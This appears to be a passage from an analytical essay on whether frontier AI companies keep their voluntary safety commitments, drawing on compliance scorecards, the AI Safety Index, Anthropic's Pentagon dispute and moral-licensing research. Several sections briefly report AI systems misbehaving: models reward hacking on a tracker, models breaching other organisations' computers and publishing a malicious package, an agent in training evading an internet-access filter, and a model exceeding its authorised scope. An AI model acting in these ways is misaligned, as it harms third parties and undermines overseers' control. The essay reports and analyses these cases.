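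A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it did what the question described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every question and agreed in 363 of 480 cases. All the authors settled the rest by discussion.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
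| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Six others, including Palantir and Cohere | 11 to 14 | 37% to 47% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Their average score is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results, because Palantir gets zero in the first figure and full marks in the second. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, with half scoring zero.

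OpenAI and Anthropic stood out on the commitments closest to catastrophic risk. Only these two earned full marks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and only they shared information with the government in the way the researchers required. They tied with Microsoft on protecting models. Anthropic did worst on the commitment to use AI for society's greatest challenges, such as disease and climate change, scoring zero.

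This supports the view that concerned leaders do better, but the evidence is thinner than the ranking suggests. Some low scorers, such as Salesforce, mainly build products with AI, so much of what they signed made little sense for them. The comparison is fairer within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, where OpenAI and Anthropic average 82% and the other four members (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) average 71%. The gap is about three questions in thirty, while the two scorers at first disagreed on about seven questions per company. Google also may not belong among the companies with less worried leaders, since Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, supported Amodei's proposal to slow down.

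### Seoul and the AI Safety Index

The promise that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. By Zhang and colleagues' count, eight of the twenty signatories never did. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names two signatories without a framework, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu. The index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, so its missing framework is what the hopeful view would predict. But Meta and xAI published frameworks, so a company doesn't need especially careful leadership to keep this promise.

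The index appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June, including the companies' survey answers, and graded each area against a fixed standard. The institute then averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Preparation for extreme risks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
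| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Three companies whose leaders have publicly worried about AI rank highest. But concern alone isn't enough to make a company careful. Musk has worried about AI too, and his company, xAI, gets one of the three failing grades. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and its framework has no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

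The correlation is also partly built in, because leaders can raise their company's grade by expressing concern. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another measures whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

The index measures how careful a company is more than whether it keeps its promises, but the reviewers did discuss broken ones. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this meant that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything to replace it. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

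Even so, the panel gave Anthropic's framework the best grade of the nine, and the company's overall grade stayed at the C+ it received in the previous edition, when it still had a pause commitment. If leaders who rely on a reputation for caution lose more when they break their word, that loss didn't appear in these grades, although Anthropic did face criticism.

### Disclosure and precision

Both comparisons largely measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company gets no points for guarding its models well if it doesn't disclose that it does so. Companies can also earn points despite scaling back related safety efforts. Seven months after dissolving its team for controlling superintelligence, OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research. Anthropic earned a point for its insider-threat programme, and would still have earned it after the company narrowed the range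 of insider threats its security standard had to withstand five months later.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety and has to assume that official reports are true. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not return its survey. If concerned leaders publish more, their companies will score higher even if they are no safer. The scores still have some value, because a company that publishes its tests gives outsiders a chance to find the faults in them.

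One way around the problem is to test the models themselves. The start-up Gray Swan does this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its measures is reward hacking, when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

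These differences are too large for publicity to explain. But Google's newest models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, so the ranking depends on the test. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix cheating, because customers dislike it, and none of these companies had promised a particular rate of cheating.

Counting broken promises creates the opposite bias, against companies that make precise ones. Suppose one company makes twenty promises that anyone can check and breaks three, while another makes two that are too vague to break. A critic who counts lapses will find three at the first company and none at the second, although the first kept seventeen promises that outsiders could rely on. Anthropic's tests in 2024 counted as three days late only because the company had set itself a three-month deadline.

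The same thing happened with outside evaluators. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for independent assessment of their safety practices, and adds little to what frontier companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI have been slow to deliver all of the employee-like access they pledged, and Mowshowitz was still calling OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded" in November. Meta and Nvidia also signed the accord, but they never offered employee-like access, so they had no such promise to keep.

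Nobody knows how much the two biases offset each other. A fair test would compare equally precise promises and look inside the companies to see who kept them, which no outsider has been able to do.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A company's sacrifices for a principle are harder to fake than a document. Anthropic's clearest example is its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

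Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

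Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that it violated the company's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority decided the relevant law doesn't require a supplier to be hostile. It was enough that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges also found Hegseth had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's statements about AI safety.

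In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

No earlier promise required Anthropic to refuse. The limits were terms that bound the customer, and Anthropic could have waived them. The refusal is therefore evidence that the company will defend a principle, which is not quite the same as keeping a promise. It may be a better sign of character, though, because nobody could have accused Anthropic of a breach if it had given way. Anthropic was also trying to prevent a use of Claude that it thought dangerous, rather than responding to an accident.

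The refusal cost Anthropic the contract. The company estimates that it has also lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed this. However, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company before it. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two limits in the court's opinion.

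Anthropic's limits on military use are fairly narrow. The military used Claude in its war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. The Future of Life Institute reports that when journalists asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. The institute also lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military applications and later reversed course, so the limits it held to in February 2026 were looser than its original ones.

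### Halts and a withheld model

In the summer of 2026 both companies stopped some of their own work, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and reward.

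OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company traced the attack to them a week later. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

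| Step | Did a promise require it? | Known cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests and riskier training | Apparently not; the RSP's remaining duties to delay concern extremely capable models | Several weeks of some training | After the break-ins |
| OpenAI's August pauses | In part; its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level | At least two weeks of some training; Astra still came out on 3 September | After the Hugging Face attack |
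| OpenAI's September pause | In part; its August rules covered the run that misbehaved, but not the rest | A "real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | After the agent evaded the filter |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear; its framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI has not said that they fell short | A public release planned for October | After poor test results, before any release |

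The pauses are weaker evidence of fear than they seem. Almost any company would stop and check its systems after they had hacked a third party, if only for legal reasons. The pauses would be better evidence if a company with unworried leaders had carried on after a similar incident, but there is no well-documented case to compare. The two companies also paused in the same weeks of August, so neither lost much ground to the other.

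OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because it acted on a test result before the public had the model. But a model that goes beyond what its user has authorised is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay as well. The delay was also short. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reported had matched Anthropic's newest model on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another.

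Anthropic's delay of its next model by at least six weeks looks most like a precaution, since no promise required it. But the delay came after months of incidents, and Anthropic chose how long it would last.

### Firm on one principle, loose on another

Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand two days after it removed its pause commitment, so both its defenders and its critics can cite its conduct that week.

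Critics can fairly reply that the refusal is weak evidence about safety promises. The contract was worth $200 million, less than 1% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised that month. Keeping the pause commitment might have meant months or years without a new model. A leader who reasons that his company must stay at the frontier would accept losing the contract but not the delay, so both decisions are what we would expect from indispensability reasoning.

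This reply underrates the refusal in two ways. The consequences grew more severe after Anthropic refused, and it still hadn't given in by late November, even after losing in the appeals court. The refusal also went against the company's usual reasoning. Another AI company could supply the Pentagon with fewer restrictions, so Anthropic could have argued that it was safer to accept the term and keep some influence over how soldiers use AI. That same week, Kaplan was defending the end of the pause commitment by arguing that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Amodei may have felt, like Bernard Williams, that he was specially responsible for what his own product did, even if a competitor's product might replace it. His conduct is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that he thought Anthropic could stay at the frontier without the Pentagon.

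Whichever is right, the refusal makes it harder to excuse other lapses by claiming that competition leaves a responsible company no choice. It shows that Anthropic can keep to a limit when rivals don't and the government is punishing it for doing so.

Average scores can mislead. If a company makes thirty promises, keeps the twenty-nine easy ones and breaks the one that could threaten its place at the frontier if kept, it will score 97%, and it may well deserve to rank above a competitor that kept twenty. But someone relying on the thirtieth promise needs to know what the company has done when a promise threatened its position. At Anthropic the best example is the pause commitment. At OpenAI it would be the promise to stop competing with a careful rival, which nobody has yet been able to test.

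## Whether the belief causes the lapses or excuses them

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies belong at the frontier, and both companies have fallen short of their promises. The belief may have caused the shortfalls, but it could also be connected to them in other ways, such as by excusing them.

The belief could have played one of three roles when Harbor, the invented company, cut its outside testing from thirty days to six. If the chief executive thought the world would be in danger if the rival kept its lead, and shortened the tests for that reason alone, the belief was the cause. If Harbor needed sales before the end of the quarter, and someone thought of the rival only when writing the announcement, the belief was an excuse. The belief acted as a permission if the chief executive had resisted the pressure for sales for months, until it occurred to him that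 a richer Harbor would also make the world safer. He would then have shortened the tests for the money, but he wouldn't have done it without the belief.

Without the belief, Harbor's chief executive would still have shortened the tests in the excuse case, but not in the other two. Without the sales pressure, he would have shortened them only in the case where the belief was the cause. Nobody can run either experiment on a real company, but psychologists have studied whether people reason in these ways.

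### Licences, justifications and exceptions

The main evidence for permission is research on moral licensing, the idea that people who have just behaved well feel freer to behave badly. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three experiments on Princeton students. In one, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white man for some students and a white woman or a Black man for others, and most students picked the strongest. They then rated whether a second job, in a workplace hostile to women or to Black people, suited one group better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured men or white people, students who had the chance to pick a woman or a Black man for the first job averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4.

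Monin and Miller pointed out that picking an obviously better candidate proves very little about anyone's prejudices, but the students acted as if it did. They argued that such credentials make people more comfortable voicing a dubious opinion they already hold, but don't make them want to voice one. Permission worked the same way at Harbor. A founder who has warned the world about extinction has much better credentials than those students had.

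The effect has mostly disappeared in later research. The first meta-analysis, a study that pools many experiments, put it at 0.31 standard deviations, which means that the average person with credentials behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group. But journals prefer striking results, and when researchers corrected for this in 2019, the estimate fell to 0.18 by one method and −0.05 by another. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 American adults and found almost no effect when the second question was about race (0.02 to 0.08). When it was about gender, people who had been offered a strong female candidate favoured men less afterwards, the opposite of licensing (−0.50 to −0.38).

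In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. They think moral licensing depends on whether other people are watching. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when participants knew that others could see what they did, and −0.01 when nobody could. People may therefore be relying more on a good reputation than on a good conscience. However, the 0.51 estimate comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and its plausible range is 0.00 to 0.79. The difference between observed and unobserved participants also fits poorly with one of Monin and Miller's experiments, in which students still leaned towards white candidates when the second experimenter didn't know about their first choice, though that experiment had only 30 participants.

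People may also earn credentials on purpose. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist tried to appear non-racist beforehand. A company's display of virtue before a lapse could therefore be preparation for it. But the clearest pair of events at Anthropic happened in the wrong order for either kind of licensing, because the company removed its pause commitment two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms.

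The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is closer to how executives talk. He argued that people can keep their moral standards and still avoid condemning themselves by describing their actions in acceptable terms. They may claim a worthy purpose, point to others who do worse, spread the responsibility across a group, or play down the harm. Each of these has a counterpart in the defences of removing the pause commitment: that safety research needs a company at the frontier, that other developers have weaker protections, that the problem is one of collective action, and that Anthropic's models might add no risk.

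But a leader with a good reason to break a promise would say the same things. If other developers really are more careless, saying so is accurate. Bandura's theory can explain how a leader could do wrong with a clear conscience, but outsiders still have to work out whether he did wrong.

Terry Price, a philosopher who studies leadership, treats the belief as the cause. In *Explaining ethical failures of leadership*, Price (2000) argued that leadership itself leads a person to believe that he is an exception to moral rules binding everyone else, an argument he later developed into a book (Price, 2005). People usually assume instead that leaders who fail morally knew better and gave in to temptation. In Price's view, leaders go wrong because they care about their group's goals, and so overlook limits on how they may pursue them or the interests of people outside the group. He still holds leaders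 responsible for such mistakes.

Hartman's (2006) review of Price's *Understanding Ethical Failures in Leadership* found the book convincing on the dangers that remain when a leader isn't greedy, but complained that it says very little about rationalisation. People often make exceptions for themselves because it suits them and find the reasons later. Hartman mentions that Churchill, when told he had been rude to a secretary, replied "But I am a great man!", and doubts that this was an intellectual error.

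Price's account fits the two companies only partly. Anthropic recommended strict safeguards for the whole industry and said it couldn't follow all of them alone, an excuse any competitor could use too. It didn't claim that a pause rule should bind every company but itself. The exception Price describes is in the safer-hands premise, where a leader thinks racing is dangerous if any company but his own does it. Anthropic also meets one of the tests Price took from Martin Luther King's civil disobedience, since it announced the removal openly. King also accepted the penalty for breaking the law, but Anthropic faced no comparable penalty.

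### From students to companies

Laboratory findings are weak evidence about companies. The students answered hypothetical questions within minutes, had nothing at stake and decided alone. They risked seeming prejudiced, which is quite different from breaking a public promise. Anthropic rewrote its policy over a year, with drafts, staff discussion and a board, so a passing feeling of virtue can't explain much of it. A process that long leaves more room for the errors Bandura and Price describe, in which people talk themselves and each other into a conclusion.

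The result for observed participants might apply better to these executives, because journalists and employees watch them closely. It would also help explain why the Future of Life Institute's experts left Anthropic's overall grade unchanged after the company removed the commitment. But the experts may have thought the new policy was about as good as the old one. The research shows at most that the belief could work as a permission.

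### Four tests

One test is whether leaders recorded the reasoning before the lapse. If the belief caused the lapse, they should have applied it to the broken promise in earlier documents. If the belief only made the lapse seem permissible, it should also appear early, but alongside signs of other pressures. An excuse can appear for the first time in the announcement.

Suppose someone thinks all three explanations are equally likely, and expects to find an early record 80% of the time if the belief was the cause, 60% if it was a permission and 20% if it was an excuse. If she finds one, she should change the chances to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an early record counts strongly against an excuse and hardly separates a cause from a permission.

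Another test is which rivals prompt lapses. If the belief causes the lapses, they should depend on how careless the rival is, because a leader who wants AI in safe hands has little reason to race a careful company. If money causes them, any fast competitor should be enough to prompt one.

Neither indispensability reasoning nor commercial pressure can explain any lapses that bring no competitive gain. If the belief is only an excuse, we should expect companies whose leaders don't hold it to have the same kinds of lapses and explain them differently.

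The table covers the main episodes at both companies. Two of them, the release of Claude 3 and the search for investment from the Gulf, may not count as lapses, since no written promise ruled them out.

| Episode | Stated reason | Link to the race | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: late and incomplete tests, 2023–24 | Inexperience | None visible | The stated reason is probably right |
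| Anthropic: release of Claude 3, 2024 | The race had already begun, so it had to stay on the frontier | Direct, but explained afterwards | Revenue; listeners mistook a plan for a promise |
| Anthropic: wider exception to the pause commitment, 2024 | Not among the changes it highlighted | Direct; a rival's conduct triggers the exception | The first exception was too narrow |
| Anthropic: no early definition of ASL-4, 2025 | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels | Possible; a missing definition could have delayed a model | Nobody knew how to write it |
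| Anthropic: weaker protection against insiders, 2025 | Insider theft mattered less to the risks in question | Indirect; about a week before a release | An unrealistic target |
| Anthropic: Gulf investment, 2025 | Harder to stay on the frontier without it | Direct, in a private message | Any company would want the capital |
| Anthropic: pause commitment removed, 2026 | Stopping alone wouldn't help; design flaws | Direct, with a long record | Fundraising; no law; an unworkable promise |
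| OpenAI: for-profit arm, 2019, and end of the profit cap, 2025 | Cost of computing; many strong competitors | Direct in the founders' emails of 2017 | Financial return, which the emails also mention |
| OpenAI: computing power for long-term safety, 2023–24 | None for the reported shortfall | Unknown | Products needed the chips |
| OpenAI: one week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | Denied cutting corners | Reportedly timed to precede Google's event | Publicity |
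| OpenAI: persuasion no longer tracked, 2025 | Outside its definition of severe harm | None visible | Less work; a narrower view of the danger |
| OpenAI: clause on adjusting to rivals, 2025 | A careless rival raises the risk anyway | Direct, but it never claims that OpenAI must lead | Wants the freedom to match competitors |
| OpenAI: promise to stop competing missing from its principles, 2026 | None specific; share AI so that nobody dominates | Possible; the promise could have required it to give up its place | A new philosophy; no wish to help a competitor |
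| OpenAI: framework not updated before Astra, 2026 | None | Unclear | Surprise at how capable the model was |

In five of the fourteen rows, the company or its leaders gave competition or the need to stay at the frontier as a reason. They said, publicly or privately, that the company had to keep its place in only three of those rows, all at Anthropic. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2017, but the company's public reasons for the for-profit were financial.

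The evidence that the belief came before the lapse is strongest for the pause commitment. In October 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but that he was unsure about partial pauses because they might leave the field to people less worried about the risks. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing its commitment more than two years later, so he did not invent the argument for the announcement. But this doesn't show that he weighed the argument fairly.

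Rivals' conduct explains the timing of the lapses less well. Anthropic removed the pause commitment while saying the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI has never announced using its adjustment clause. It seems to have set GPT-4o's launch date according to Google's calendar, but nobody at OpenAI is on record as saying Google was being careless. Several lapses came shortly before a company's own releases, but almost any explanation would predict that, because safety promises are most likely to interfere then.

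Anthropic's late tests are the clearest lapses without a competitive gain, since a three-day delay gave the company no advantage. Other lapses may have brought small gains that outsiders can't see, such as fewer staff hours spent on tests.

Meta provides some evidence that companies can break safety commitments without holding this belief. Its leaders have not built the company around a fear of catastrophe, and it also weakened or dropped its pledge to pause. But Meta might have kept its pledge if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept theirs, in which case the belief could have led to lapses at a company that didn't hold it.

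### Revenue, fundraising and personal stakes

The need for money is the most obvious competing explanation for the lapses. A frontier company needs billions of dollars of computing power, and whoever provides it will expect a return. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, its largest investor and computing supplier, offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and he was back within days. Critics conclude that only companies that behave like profit-maximisers stay at the frontier, whatever their founders believe. On this view, a leader who refused to run a company that way would lose his funding to one who agreed, so the leaders who remained would act alike and differ only in how they explained their decisions.

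Commercial pressure explains a lot, including why two companies with such different cultures have loosened similar rules. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in the month it raised $30 billion, and an investor would surely prefer a company that hadn't promised to stop training. But Anthropic was also seeking money in July 2025 and sold shares to the public in November 2026, so almost anything it did would fall close to a funding round. And if Anthropic had cared only about revenue, it would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

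Commercial pressure can also influence a company without anyone there being insincere. Karnofsky argues openly that safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He thinks a company that gave business needs almost no weight wouldn't stay competitive, and other developers wouldn't copy its practices. Because the company's income is part of his safety argument, an outsider can't separate his belief from the commercial motive by asking him.

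Personal wealth creates a similar problem. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that his marriage to Anthropic's president gave him a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. After he defended the removal of the pause commitment, one reader was astonished that people had written long replies without mentioning the conflict of interest. The reader had a point, because a commitment to stop training for years would have threatened the value of Anthropic's shares. Amodei, the other founders and any employee who owns stock have the same conflict.

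Karnofsky deserves credit for his disclosure, but it doesn't tell readers how much to discount his argument. His 2023 support for a worldwide pause went against his financial interest, although he risked little by it because he didn't expect one to happen. Shareholders have a reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would destroy their company too. However, the founders would keep much of the gain from leading the field, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. This gives us reason to expect the founders to accept more risk than the public would, even if they are honest and careful.

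### Missing laws and premature promises

Karnofsky says these safety policies were invented when hopes for regulation were roughly at their peak. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had recently begun warning of catastrophe, the United States was about to issue an executive order on AI, and Britain was about to hold a summit on it. Governments mostly didn't turn the policies into law, so a company that kept the strictest promises would have been the only one bound by them.

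This explanation overlaps with indispensability reasoning, but it doesn't need the safer-hands premise, because even a careless company would dislike being the only one under a burdensome rule. The explanation applies best to the pause commitment and hardly at all to GPT-4o's tests. It is also incomplete, because some rules did arrive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies signed, allows a developer to proceed only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. One critic asked Karnofsky how this differed from the regulation he said was missing. The code does differ from a law that decides when to stop, because it leaves the judgement largely to the company. But Anthropic can't treat weak laws as entirely outside its influence, since in 2024 it asked California to remove a power to sue before any catastrophe was imminent.

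Some promises were also impossible to keep when companies made them, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's security goals. This explains the testing lapses well, and probably the undefined safety level too. It also explains why Anthropic needed to change its pause commitment, but not why it chose to keep training instead of waiting.

If bad drafting fully explained the lapses, companies should tighten promises that prove too weak about as often as they loosen ones that prove too strict. The table lists only lapses, so it can't show whether they do. Both companies have added duties, such as Anthropic's risk reports and the stricter rules OpenAI adopted after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the additions have mostly been reports, monitoring and reviews, while the largest loosening removed a duty to stop. Drafting errors would not obviously produce that pattern, but loosening the promises that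 are most burdensome to keep would.

### What two companies can prove

Examples from two companies can disprove sweeping claims. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that a company whose leaders think they are indispensable doesn't necessarily give up every costly principle. Its chief executive cited the need to stay at the frontier as a reason to set a principle aside in a private message about Gulf money, written before he took the money, so leaders don't always bring up this reasoning only afterwards.

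The records of OpenAI and Anthropic can't show how often the belief leads to lapses, or how many promises the companies would have kept without it. The leaders of both companies have held the belief for years, and a belief that stays the same can't by itself explain why they kept one promise and broke another. Something else must have changed, such as how much keeping a promise would hurt the business, and a purely commercial company would respond to that too. The companies also aren't independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought some of its arguments with them, and both companies face the same investors, customers and rivals.

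I think permission fits most of the direct cases in the table, including the pause commitment, but it is the hardest of the three to disprove.

The explanation that the belief excuses the lapses requires only sincere belief and ordinary commercial pressure, and both companies have plenty of each. Dated internal records could test this explanation, as the founders' emails did for OpenAI's early years. Another test would come if a more careful rival pulled clearly ahead. A leader moved by the belief should then be willing to ease off, while one who had used it as an excuse would be more likely to start finding fault with the rival's safety record.
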